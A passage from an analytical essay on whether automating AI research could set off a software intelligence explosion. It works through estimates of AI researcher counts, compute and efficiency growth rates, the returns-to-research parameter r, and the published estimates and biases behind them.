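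A more recent estimate is based on memory, because a running model takes up memory as well as processing power. In *How many AI agents could run on the AI chips shipped through 2027?*, Jason Li of Epoch AI (2026) calculates that the world's supply of these chips could run between 33 and 171 million agents at once using the most advanced models, or billions using efficient open models. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used between 20 and 30 percent of the world's AI computing power in 2025. With the same share of this supply, they could run roughly 7 to 51 million of the advanced agents. Each agent could work day and night, so the result is at least as high as the earlier head counts.

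### Growing 25-fold a year

Much of the case for rapid growth rests on a calculation by MacAskill and Moorhouse. They estimate that the computing power needed to run a model of a given ability falls tenfold each year, while the computing power available for running models grows 2.5-fold. At those rates, the number of copies that can be run grows 25-fold a year, doubling about every 11 weeks.

Suppose there were 100,000 AI researchers as good as human experts, and their number grew by 2,400 percent a year. They would outnumber the world's ten million human researchers after about 17 months, during which the human workforce would have grown by 6 percent. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe AI research effort as growing 600 times faster than human research effort, but they get this figure by dividing 2,400 percent by the 4 percent yearly growth in human effort, which is misleading because growth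 compounds. Measured in doublings per year, AI effort still grows about 80 times faster.

The tenfold figure comes from prices. In late 2022 OpenAI charged $20 per million tokens for a version of GPT-3.5, and less than three years later a better model cost about $0.04. MacAskill and Moorhouse support the figure with a theoretical argument that doubling "effective training compute" (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) roughly halves the cost of running a model. But a calculation in their footnote implies that halving the running cost takes four times the effective training compute. They estimate that effective training compute grows about tenfold a year. With the footnote's relationship, running costs would fall only about threefold a year, and the workforce would grow eightfold a year instead of 25-fold.

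Newer price data support the higher figure. In *The plunging price of thought*, Emberson and Roodman of Epoch AI (2026) found that the cost of reaching a given level of performance on five benchmarks in maths, science and games of skill has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found yearly declines of 9-fold to 900-fold, depending on the task, so the average may not apply to research.

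Prices also fall for reasons other than better software. A company may accept a lower profit margin, and chips get cheaper. Epoch AI's dashboard shows the performance of AI chips per dollar rising by 49 percent a year. If buyers got the full benefit, this would account for a factor of 1.49 out of the 13 and leave about 9 for everything else. Removing it avoids counting better chips twice, because the other half of the calculation, the growth in computing power, already includes them.

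For computing power, the 2026 figures depend on what one counts:

- The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, according to the dashboard.
- The total installed in the world has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, by Epoch AI's estimate.
- OpenAI's own computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, according to Josh You of Epoch AI in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

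Multiplying each by 9 gives growth of about 22-fold, 30-fold and 36-fold a year, or a doubling every 10 to 12 weeks. MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate has therefore held up well. Li reported an even higher figure for hardware in November 2026, finding that the world's capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing power. But multiplying 4.6 by 9 would overstate growth by counting faster memory and better connections between chips twice, since they also lower the price of running a model.

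MacAskill and Moorhouse think 25-fold is probably too low, because a developer could use better software to run smarter researchers instead of more of them. They cite an informal estimate by Anthropic that improvements made after the main training run add another factor of three, which would raise growth to 75-fold. It is doubtful that this factor should be added to the price data, because the fall in prices already includes any such improvements that helped a small, cheap model match an older, larger one.

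All these rates also come from a period when training runs were growing quickly, which is one reason small models improved. Efficiency might rise more slowly with a fixed supply of chips. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, training runs stop growing and AI research sets off no feedback loop, but AI research effort still grows fivefold a year for a decade, which doubles the workforce every five months.

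### Could a company scale up within weeks?

An 11-week doubling time suggests that a company could multiply its research workforce within weeks, but this depends on where the chips come from.

**Moving existing chips to research** is the fastest way to add AI researchers. The company already has the chips and the weights, and Chan and colleagues expect it to put an improved system to work on research almost immediately. Something like this has already begun. Edelman and Emberson of Epoch AI wrote in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, had recently been doubling roughly every month. At that pace, use would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, so the pace can last only while the agents use a small part of the company's computing power.

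After that, the company runs out of chips to move. Epoch AI estimates that about 44 percent of OpenAI's chips were running models in 2025, and the rest were used for training and experiments. The head counts are already based on using the whole 44 percent for research. Moving the rest as well would multiply the workforce by only 2.3 and leave the new researchers no chips for experiments.

Moving chips from customers to research is expensive. The newsletter The AI Corner quotes the analyst Dylan Patel as saying that AI companies' revenues are reaching $60 million to $70 million per megawatt of computing. At that rate, moving 100 megawatts to research would cost $6 billion to $7 billion in lost sales. Patel still expects companies to shift more of their chips from customers to training because the companies think more advanced AI will be worth far more, but he concedes that most people disagree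 with him.

The sacrifice may be getting larger. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. Companies also need the revenue to pay for chips. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You. If it stopped serving customers, investors would have to fund that spending.

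On the other hand, an AI researcher doesn't have to be very productive to justify the cost of the chips it runs on. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 could do an hour of a programmer's work, on tasks within its ability, for $1 to $10, compared with $50 to $100 for the programmer.

**Installing new chips and building data centres** takes much longer. A data centre that draws a gigawatt, about as much power as a million US homes, takes about two years to build. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. That is three times what OpenAI was using to run models when Epoch AI estimated it could run 7 million workers, so by the same arithmetic this site could run about 22 million.

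A company that decides today to build more computing capacity than it had planned will wait about two years for the extra capacity. The world's capacity still grows every month because companies started many such projects years ago. At current rates, installed computing power worldwide doubles about every seven months.

An AI company can get chips sooner by renting or buying them from others, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used less than a third of the world's AI computing power in 2025. But this can't go on for long. If the three companies started with a quarter of the total, and their computing power grew fourfold a year while the total tripled, they would be using all of it within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the world's supply.

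**Building chip factories** also takes years, which limits that supply. An AI chip needs an advanced processor, a special kind of fast memory, and a packaging process that joins the two. Epoch AI found that the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90 percent of the world's output of this memory and packaging in 2025, but a far smaller share of advanced processors. Manufacturers could therefore make more processors for AI by making fewer for phones and other products. Almost no memory or packaging capacity is left to divert, so further growth requires new production lines. Growth has already slowed. The computing power of newly sold AI chips grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown 2.5-fold a year since then.

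A company could thus realistically make the first large jump in the number of AI researchers within weeks, but adding hardware after that would take longer. Suppose that in January a company finished a model that could do all the work of its human researchers. By February it might have millions of copies at work, if it were willing to turn customers away. By the following January, new chips would have multiplied that number by about three, and software efficiency gains at their recent pace would have multiplied it by about nine. The chips would arrive on a schedule fixed years earlier. The software gains would come mostly from the company's own research, which its new AI researchers could speed up.

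## When growth in researchers outruns rising difficulty

A one-off jump in the number of researchers, faster growth in their number, and a software feedback loop would all speed up research at first. The size and duration of the gain depend largely on λ and β.

### A single jump

The growth rate of a technology is δL^λ / A^β, where L is the number of researchers and A is the technology's current level. If a company multiplies its researchers by N overnight, A has not yet changed, so the growth rate rises by a factor of N^λ. MacAskill and Moorhouse set λ to 3/4, so 100 times as many researchers make progress about 32 times as fast. With λ = 1 they would make progress 100 times as fast, and with λ = 0.5 only ten times as fast.

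For the whole economy, they combine this λ with a β of 2.4, which they take from Bloom and colleagues. If the number of researchers grows by 4 percent a year, technology then improves by 1.25 percent a year. If the world's research workforce instead grew 100-fold overnight and then went back to growing by 4 percent a year, technology would at first improve by 40 percent a year. Ideas would also get harder to find much faster than before, so the rate of improvement would fall to 21 percent after one year and to about 4 percent after ten. In those ten years, the world would make as much progress as in 83 years at the 1.25 percent rate.

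Growth returns to its old rate once the extra difficulty cancels out the extra researchers, which happens when A^β is N^λ times what it would otherwise have been. Technology is then N^(λ/β), or N^r, times as advanced. Here r is 0.31, so a 100-fold jump in researchers eventually leaves technology 4.2 times as advanced as it would otherwise have been, or about 115 years ahead.

### A workforce that multiplies every year

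In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, AI research effort matches human research effort and then grows fivefold a year for a decade. Using the same λ and β, they calculate that technology becomes around 50 times as advanced, which is more than 300 years of ordinary progress.

Their footnote describes fivefold growth "in the decade", which could be read as the total, but the result requires fivefold growth every year. Their table confirms this, since it lists a ten-million-fold increase, which is about 5^10. If the workforce grew only fivefold over the whole decade, technology would improve by about 21 percent, or 15 years' worth of progress.

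To reproduce the projection, it helps to rearrange the law of motion:

d(A^β)/dt = βδL^λ

Each year's research adds to A^β. Solving this for a workforce that multiplies by five every year gives:

| Years | Research workforce | Level of technology | Years of ordinary progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 25 | 1.1 | 8 |
| 4 | 625 | 1.8 | 47 |
| 6 | 15,625 | 4.4 | 119 |
| 8 | 390,625 | 12 | 199 |
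| 10 | 9.8 million | 33 | 279 |

The final figures are a little lower than the published ones. If the workforce instead jumps fivefold at the start of each year, technology ends up 49 times as advanced, or 313 years ahead. MacAskill and Moorhouse probably got their numbers this way. The difference hardly matters, since even the lower figure is nearly three centuries.

Progress takes a few years to reach full speed. By the sixth year it has settled at about 65 percent a year, the rate the steady-growth rule predicts, and each further year brings about 40 years' worth of ordinary progress. It then stops accelerating because difficulty rises as fast as the workforce grows.

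Even a workforce that grew much more slowly could produce a century of progress in a decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that this would require research effort to roughly double every year. In continuous time, the requirement is slightly higher, about 2.2-fold a year.

I would not put much weight on the exact number of centuries. The values of λ and β come from a period when the workforce grew by about 4 percent a year, and the projection applies them to a ten-million-fold increase. It also assumes that thinking can replace all other research work, including physical experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse try a less favourable equation, in which each doubling of the workforce adds a fixed amount to the pace of progress. Technology then grows by about 20 percent a year instead of the usual 1.5 percent, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. They concede that the case for a century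 of progress in a decade is then no longer clear.

The scenario's fivefold yearly growth combines a factor of 2 from additional chips with a factor of 2.5 from more efficient software. MacAskill and Moorhouse take the software gains as given, but AI researchers could work on software too, and then the size of the workforce would affect its growth rate.

### When researchers improve their own software

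In the software feedback loop, the number of AI researchers depends on computing power and software efficiency (L = C × A). Putting this into the law of motion gives:

dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing by A turns this into a growth rate:

growth rate of A = δC^λ A^(λ−β)

With a fixed number of chips, only software efficiency, A, changes. Each doubling of A doubles the number of researchers, which multiplies the pace of progress by 2^λ, but it also makes further improvements harder, which divides the pace by 2^β. Progress therefore accelerates if λ is larger than β, continues at the same percentage rate if the two are equal, and slows down if λ is smaller. Because r is λ divided by β, these cases correspond to an r above 1, equal to 1 and below 1.

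Suppose that λ is 1 and the first doubling of software efficiency takes 12 months:

| r | β | First four doublings, in months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 12, 24, 48, 96 |

More intuitively, the dividing line is 1 because r is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of all the research effort so far. If software doubles less than once, the workforce grows too slowly to double total effort again in the same time. When λ is 1, A^β is proportional to total effort, once that total is much larger than at the start. Doubling the total therefore doubles A^β, which raises A by 1/β doublings, and 1/β equals r in this case. For other values of λ, software still doubles r times per doubling of total effort if effort grows steadily.

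In the first row of the table, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into 41 months. Software will not become infinitely good, so the equation must become inaccurate before then.

Progress accelerates whenever r is above 1, but how quickly it accelerates also depends on λ. Chan and colleagues work through an example with a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, the averages of estimates from three areas of AI research. Each doubling then takes 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress is more than ten times as fast after about 17 months. But a λ above 1 means that researchers help each other more than they get in each other's way, which is the opposite of the stepping-on-toes effect. With the same r and a λ of 1, progress takes about 23 months to become ten times as fast, and with a λ of 0.5 it takes about 44.

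### More chips when r is below 1

When r is below 1, progress fizzles out only if the number of chips stays fixed, but AI companies buy more chips every year.

Suppose computing power grows at a rate g and software efficiency at a rate s. The number of AI researchers then grows at g + s. The pace of software progress is steady when difficulty rises exactly as fast as research effort pushes forward, a condition that *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* derives in a more general form. Here it becomes:

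βs = λ(g + s), and therefore s = λg / (β − λ)

Without the feedback loop, software would grow at λg/β. The loop multiplies this rate by 1/(1 − r), so it doubles the rate if r is 0.5 and makes it five times as high if r is 0.8.

The effect is large at current rates of investment. If a company's computing power triples every year and r is 0.5, automated researchers eventually triple its software efficiency every year as well. Human researchers would improve it 1.7-fold a year if their number grew as fast as the computing power. If r is 0.8, software efficiency eventually grows 81-fold a year with automated researchers, compared with 2.4-fold with human researchers.

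"Eventually" can mean several years. With an r of 0.8, a λ of 1 and software that initially improves threefold a year, the growth rate takes about three years to come within 10 percent of its final value. During that time, outsiders would see progress accelerate, just as they would with an r above 1. If the company then stopped adding chips, progress would slow down with an r below 1 but keep accelerating with an r above 1.

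An r of 0.9 and an r of 1.1 therefore differ less in practice than the words "fizzle" and "explosion" suggest, at least while investment continues. This is useful to know when r is hard to measure.

### Shulman's argument from computer chips

In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, Shulman explained why the history of computer chips makes a self-reinforcing loop plausible. He compares the growth in the number of chip researchers with what they produced, whereas some people look at the growth in researchers and conclude that diminishing returns will eventually end progress. The number of researchers rose 18-fold, or about four doublings, while the amount of computing a dollar could buy grew about a millionfold, or 20 doublings. Each doubling of the workforce therefore came with between four and five doublings of computing per dollar.

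Those gains could not add to the workforce, because a better chip does not produce another chip engineer. If AI systems did the engineers' work, better chips would add to the workforce, because the extra computing power could run more of those systems. About four of the 20 doublings would offset the growing difficulty of research, and the other 16 would speed up research.

With λ = 1 in the law of motion, keeping up the pace after each doubling of computing takes about 15 percent more labour, but the doubling supplies 100 percent more. Each doubling therefore takes 58 percent as long as the one before. If the first takes 24 months, the next three take 14, 8 and just under 5 months.

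The ratio is approximate, partly because Bloom and colleagues counted transistors, while Shulman talks about computing per dollar. Shulman also makes the argument conditional on AI systems being able to supply whatever the research needs. If the research needs other inputs too, those eventually become the bottleneck.

The condition is hard to meet for chips because factories have to manufacture each new design. A better design also improves only the chips made afterward, whereas a company can install better software on all the chips it already has. Shulman therefore expects software to matter most in an intelligence explosion, and uses chips as an example mainly because their history is well documented. Shulman cites early evidence that the efficiency of AI software was doubling in less than a year, while the workforce took several years to double.

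Shulman thinks the loop can matter before AI systems match people at everything, depending on how much they add. A fax machine that makes office workers 0.1 percent more productive also helps the company that makes fax machines, but far too little to set off explosive growth. Shulman would look for the point where AI raises human researchers' output by 50 or 100 percent. If that shortened the doubling time of AI software from eight months to four, the improved systems might add 200 percent in the next round.

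### Eth and Davidson's argument about software

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson make a detailed case for software in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They assume that AI systems can do every task in AI software research and that the amount of hardware stays fixed from then on.

They estimate that the efficiency of AI software was doubling about every six months. Their rough guess is that full automation could initially shorten this to a month or two, making progress three to six times as fast. With λ at 3/4, that speedup requires a workforce only 4 to 11 times as large. The head counts in the previous section suggest a much larger speedup. Going from 10,000 people to 20 million would multiply the workforce by 2,000 and, by the same formula, the pace by 300.

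One possible reason for the lower figure is that the first systems to match human experts may need a lot of compute to run. Eth and Davidson consider a system that thinks for thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one. Ten million copies of it would do the work of only a few thousand people. Efficiency improvements would then reduce the compute each copy needs, so the jump would be more gradual.

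They explain what happens next with a toy model in which AI systems write research papers. The model starts with one AI system, which writes one paper a month. After two papers, software is twice as efficient, so the same hardware can run two systems.

- **Progress slows down** if the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. Two systems need three months for six papers, and four systems need four and a half months for 18. The workforce doubles each time, but the amount of work triples.
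- **Progress speeds up** if the next doubling takes only three papers. Two systems finish them in a month and a half. If the number of papers keeps growing by half each time, four systems need just over a month for the doubling after that.

Research gets harder in both versions, but the outcome depends on whether each doubling takes more or less than twice as many papers as the last. The value of r is about 0.6 if the number of papers needed triples with each doubling, and about 1.7 if it grows by half.

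They then replace the papers with r. They count an improvement in ability as a doubling of software if it raises the AI systems' combined output as much as doubling efficiency would. In one example, the first doubling after full automation takes a month. If r is 0.7, the following doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows, but software still becomes about 30 times as good in under a year. If r is 3, the following doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. These figures ignore the stepping-on-toes effect, which is the same as setting λ to 1.

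Eth and Davidson very roughly equate a 30-fold improvement with a year of recent progress in leading AI systems from better software, better hardware and higher spending combined. The first example therefore suggests that even if r were below 1 and a company bought no more chips, the first year after full automation might bring as much progress as a normal year does now, starting from systems that could already do all AI research.

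An r of exactly 1 is unlikely to occur by chance. But Eth and Davidson suggest that people could keep progress close to a constant rate by adding restrictions when it seems too fast and lifting them when it seems too slow, much as governments imposed and lifted lockdowns during the COVID pandemic.

The value of r will also change over time. It must eventually fall to zero, because more research achieves nothing at the physical limit of what a given amount of hardware can do. Individual components can reach their limits early. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives the example of low-level code that already runs at 50 percent efficiency and so can improve only by a factor of two. Eth and Davidson reply that there is no good reason to expect the overall limit to lie just above the first systems that can replace human researchers. They add that the sooner such systems arrive, the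 less likely r is to have already fallen below 1.

They take two objections seriously. One is that AI software improved while computing power was also growing quickly. More chips meant more and larger experiments, and each new scale may have offered easy improvements that nobody had been able to try before. They lower their best guess for r from between 1 and 4 to between 0.5 and 2 because researchers with fixed hardware would run out of these improvements.

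The other objection is that each new generation of AI systems takes months to train. They answer that more efficient training can also be quicker. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, a company can use a factor of three to cut a two-month run to about 20 days and the remaining factor of ten to train a larger system. They expect training time to delay an intelligence explosion rather than prevent one.

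They consider it "at least decently likely" that software progress would accelerate on fixed hardware, but say that nobody can be confident either way. A stronger conclusion would be hard to defend, because the range for r extends from well below 1 to well above it.

### Does twice the computing power mean twice the researchers?

Both arguments rely on the equation L = C × A, in which doubling effective compute (computing power adjusted for software efficiency) is equivalent to doubling the number of researchers.

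This is reasonable for extra chips and for software that halves the computation each copy needs, but it concerns the number of AI researchers, not their intelligence. Whitfill and Wu point out in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that explosive growth in A implies explosive growth in at least the number of AI systems. It implies explosive growth in their intelligence too only if intelligence keeps rising without limit as effective training compute grows.

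Another difficulty is that existing estimates of r for AI research measure training efficiency, or how much computation it takes to train a system of a given ability. When training becomes twice as efficient, a company can train a more capable system on the same chips, but it can't necessarily run twice as many copies. Chan and colleagues show that the condition r > 1 still follows if the number of effective researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency, an assumption they call potentially questionable.

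Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, replaces the assumption with a number, η (eta). When the technology improves by 1 percent, each chip supplies η percent more AI research labour. The number of AI researchers is then proportional to C × A^η, and putting this into the law of motion changes the condition for acceleration from λ > β to:

λη > β, or r > 1/η

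If η is 0.5, r has to be above 2. If η is 2, an r of just over 0.5 is enough.

The evidence about η for training efficiency is limited and mixed. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's footnote calculation, halving the cost of running a model takes four times the effective training compute, which implies an η of 0.5. They also cite a study of AI systems playing a simple board game, where ten times as much training cut the computation needed during play by a factor of about 15, implying an η of about 1.2.

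A third figure for η can be calculated from numbers in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. The economists count effective researchers as the number of copies multiplied by their capabilities raised to a power, γ (gamma), which measures how well greater capability can substitute for more copies. They put γ at 0.15 to 0.3. On the same scale, a 1 percent gain in training efficiency raises capabilities by about 6.5 percent. Multiplying γ by 6.5 gives an η of between 1 and 2, so doubling training efficiency would have the same effect as having two to four times as many researchers. They warn that the estimate of γ is out of date and combines two studies of different tasks and different generations of models.

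An η of 1 is therefore a defensible middle value. But as η goes from 0.5 to 2, the dividing line for r falls from 2 to 0.5, a range about as wide as the disagreement over r itself. Until somebody measures η better, an estimate of r based on training data won't be enough to tell whether progress would accelerate.

L = C × A also assumes that AI systems do all the research. Until they do, the feedback is weaker. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* approximates its strength by multiplying the returns to research by η and by the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers rather than to human salaries and experiments. It uses the spending share because a company that spends its money well will spend more on the inputs that contribute more. If the returns to research are 2, η is 1 and AI researchers account for 20 percent of spending, the product is 0.4, and the loop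 cannot sustain an acceleration unless that share rises above 50 percent. The loop can therefore become self-sustaining as companies hand more of the work to AI, without any change in how quickly research gets harder.

### Many weak researchers and one strong one

Tadepalli has a more basic objection to counting researchers in a single unit. Counting them this way implies, implausibly, that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

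Tadepalli's alternative divides research into tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of tasks that AI systems can do at all, and efficiency is how much work they do per chip on those tasks. The tasks are complements, which means that abundant work on one cannot fully make up for a shortage of work on another. For progress to accelerate on fixed chips and with a fixed number of people, both kinds have to improve fast enough:

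- **Efficiency:** λη > β, the condition above.
- **Capability:** λμ > (1 − σ)β. Here μ (mu) is the percentage by which the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks when the technology improves by 1 percent. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily work on one task can replace work on another.

Suppose efficiency improves quickly, but humans still have to do 20 percent of the tasks. With a σ of 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, even unlimited AI labour could raise research output to at most about 62 times what the human researchers would achieve alone. If the human share falls to 10 percent, the ceiling rises to about 370 times. In this model, research can accelerate without full automation, as long as the human share shrinks quickly enough to keep raising the ceiling.

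If AI systems learn to do more tasks but do not become more efficient, the company has to spread the same chips over more tasks, and the total amount of AI labour stays the same. A fixed workforce cannot sustain even a constant growth rate, let alone a rising one. Efficiency gains expand the AI research workforce, as population growth expands the human one.

Tadepalli's model only partly removes the original problem, because within a single task it still treats one excellent piece of work as equal to a larger quantity of adequate work. This assumption is more plausible for debugging, where several adequate attempts may be as good as one by an expert, than for choosing a research question.

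## Estimates of the returns to AI research

Whether a software feedback loop speeds up or dies away depends largely on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. No laboratory is fully automated yet, so researchers have estimated r from past human research on software. They measure how quickly a kind of software became more efficient, choose a proxy for the research effort behind it, and fit the law of motion to both.

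### Fitting a curve to software progress

Software efficiency usually means how little computation a program needs to reach a fixed level of performance. The quickest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) calls this the naive method. It relies on the steady-growth rule, so its estimates can be badly wrong when a technology has been improving faster or more slowly than its research effort can sustain.

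One example is Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers test proposed changes on a shared network of computers. Erdil and colleagues converted 255 measurements of its playing strength between 2013 and 2024 into efficiency, and measured research effort by the number of tests completed each day. Efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and testing by 23 percent, so the naive method gives an r of 2.4. Fitting the whole curve gives a λ of 0.39, a β of 0.48 and an r of only 0.83. At that r, 23 percent growth in testing can sustain efficiency growth of about 19 percent a year. If the fit is right, much of Stockfish's progress was a temporary burst, which the naive method treats as permanent. The estimate of r has a standard error of 0.15, so r could still be 1.

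Most fields have far less data. For four of them, Erdil and colleagues knew only the average rate of progress over a period of years, and they measured research effort by the number of people publishing papers. A single observation cannot determine λ, β and the scale factor δ, so they started with a very wide range of possible values and gave more weight to those that best reproduced the observed progress. Their 90 percent interval for r ran from 0.03 to 37.5 before they used any data.

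| Field | Efficiency doubled every | Authors doubled every | Naive r | Fitted r (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 13 months | 1.45 | 1.4 (0.8–2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | 11 months | 18 months | 1.66 | 1.6 (0.5–3.7) |
| Logic-puzzle (SAT) solvers, 1997–2018 | 2 years | 8 years | 4.17 | 3.5 (1.3–6.9) |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 9.5 years | 1.51 | 1.1 (0.2–3.1) |

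Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, and its efficiency here means how little practice a system needs. Linear programming is a method for solving planning problems, such as allocating a budget. The doubling times for authors can be calculated from the other two figures.

For the two AI fields, the fitted values of r are almost the same as the naive ones. The fit gives an error range, but a single average rate of progress cannot show a temporary burst like the one in chess. If AI software has also been improving faster than its research effort can sustain, these values are too high.

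Separate estimates of λ and β are even less certain. For computer vision, the central estimate of λ is 1.4, with a 90 percent interval from 0.3 to 6. More years of data do not necessarily help. In the US figures from Bloom and colleagues, researchers and technology rose together so closely that 67 yearly observations provide only about as much information as three for distinguishing λ from β. Erdil and colleagues could not rule out that λ is zero in those figures, which would mean that adding researchers had no effect. They could rule this out in the chess data.

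The fields in the table may also be unusually successful. Forethought cites a survey of algorithms in general, which found that close to half of the families became essentially no more efficient over several decades on problems with very large datasets. If researchers kept working on those families, r was close to zero. AI software has clearly done better so far, but a new approach to AI might depend on a kind of algorithm that improves less.

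### Three fields of AI research

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, applied the same method to computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, counting published papers. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, with language models the highest. Chan and colleagues list the 90 percent intervals as 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21. Ho and Whitfill say the interval for language models lies above 1, so it must be the third. The other two include values at which progress on fixed chips would slow down.

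These intervals assume that the law of motion is correct and that the number of papers tracks research effort, so the true uncertainty is larger. The three results are also not fully independent, because they use the same method, starting range and kind of proxy.

Ho and Whitfill then tried a different measure of research effort, based on OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Its spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while language-model software became about three times as efficient each year. They estimated that computing made up two thirds of research spending. Growth rates have to be in logarithms for this calculation:

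r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

The estimate of r divides the growth of software efficiency by the average growth of computing and staff, weighted by spending. Dividing by the growth of staff alone would give an r of about 1.3, so whether the estimate is above or below 1 depends on whether computing counts as a research input. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if computing counts and the number of chips stops growing, all their estimates fall by two-thirds, which puts every central value below 1.

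### Ten times as fast in 17 months

The earlier example in which progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months uses the averages of these paper-based estimates, a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Each doubling of software then raises the pace of progress by a factor of 2^0.39, or 31 percent, so a tenfold increase takes 8.5 doublings. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine. The first takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 76 percent as long as the one before, so the total is:

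4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

At that point, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

A λ of 1.40 would mean that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic, but they hope that r is still about right, because errors in λ and β can cancel out when one is divided by the other.

But the 17-month figure depends on the difference between λ and β as well as their ratio. A λ of 0.7 and a β of 0.5 give an r of 1.4, almost the same as before, but each doubling then raises the pace by only 15 percent, and progress takes about 31 months to become ten times as fast. With the λ of 0.39 from the chess data and an r of 1.4, the tenfold increase takes four and a half years. The evidence for an r of 1.4 is no weaker in these cases, so 17 months is one of many possible answers.

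How soon progress speeds up also depends on how long the first doubling takes. A doubling every 4.5 months is a sixfold improvement each year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* collects estimates for language models that, excluding small training runs, range from 2.5-fold to tenfold a year. With Chan and colleagues' values of λ and β, progress becomes ten times as fast after 35 months at the lower rate and after 14 months at the higher one.

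The calculation is conservative in one respect, because it starts from today's pace and leaves out any jump from adding millions of AI researchers at once. If that jump immediately tripled the pace, progress would be ten times as fast as today after four and a half months. With an r below 1, the pace would never rise beyond the initial jump. At the bottom of the first interval, with an r of 0.73 and a λ of 1, successive doublings would take 4.5, 5.8, 7.6 and 9.8 months.

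### Why the estimates could be too high or too low

The paper-based estimates are probably too high because they attribute all of the period's progress to researchers, including progress that would have been impossible without the growth in computing power discussed earlier.

The estimates may also be too high because some improvements only work at large scale. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind most language models, which saves much computation in large training runs but relatively little in small ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate by Gundlach and colleagues (2025) that training algorithms improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Measured in doublings, small-scale progress was 44 percent as fast. If progress slowed to 44 percent of its previous rate whenever training runs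 stopped growing, an r of 1.4 would fall to about 0.6.

The slowdown might be smaller, because researchers may have favored algorithms that suit large training runs while companies kept buying more chips. A company with a fixed supply could direct its AI researchers towards algorithms that make better use of the chips it has. Still, the best ideas may be hard to identify on limited hardware. Josephson (2025) reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the algorithmic improvements that help most at scale need the most computing power to find and validate.

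Counts of authors and papers could bias r in either direction. They miss ideas from neighbouring fields, such as the transformer's "residual connections", which owe much to computer vision research. If the uncounted fields grew more slowly than the counted one, total research effort also grew more slowly than the count, and the true r is higher. The counts also miss company researchers who publish little. If their numbers grew faster than the number of papers, the true r is lower. The OpenAI measure avoids that problem but leaves out academic research, which probably grew more slowly than OpenAI, so including it would raise r. However, Ho and Whitfill note that academic ideas may contribute less to leading systems because nobody has tested them at that scale.

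Estimates of r use training efficiency as a stand-in for running efficiency, and nobody knows which way this biases them. In image recognition, training efficiency doubled every 16 months and running efficiency every 15, according to OpenAI data that Forethought cites. For language models, Forethought gives a doubling time of about eight months for training efficiency and less than four months for the number of tokens a dollar buys. This gap suggests the estimates of r are too low, but cheaper chips and smaller profit margins account for part of the fall in price.

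The estimates also leave out most post-training gains, which makes them too low. Post-training covers what developers do after the main training run, such as training on particular tasks or connecting the model to other software. Forethought cites an analysis in which a single post-training innovation often improved performance on particular tasks by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and occasionally by as much as a roughly hundredfold increase would. The highest estimate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a tenfold yearly gain, covers the whole development process. Using it in the OpenAI calculation raises r from 0.96 to 2. That result may be too high, since it combines a newer estimate of progress with older figures for staff and chips, but leaving out post-training could matter as much as the biases that make the estimates too high.

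Every estimate is also limited to human researchers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports a METR test in which an AI agent tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that people compete to train quickly. From interviews with contributors, METR estimated that each 1 percent improvement takes about $2,500 of human labour. The agent found its first improvements much more cheaply, but it made almost no further progress once spending reached the low thousands of dollars. This was a single run on one task, and later systems may keep making progress for longer. If the pattern is general, though, AI researchers will exhaust the easy improvements quickly and then have a lower r than people do.

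### A condition with three terms

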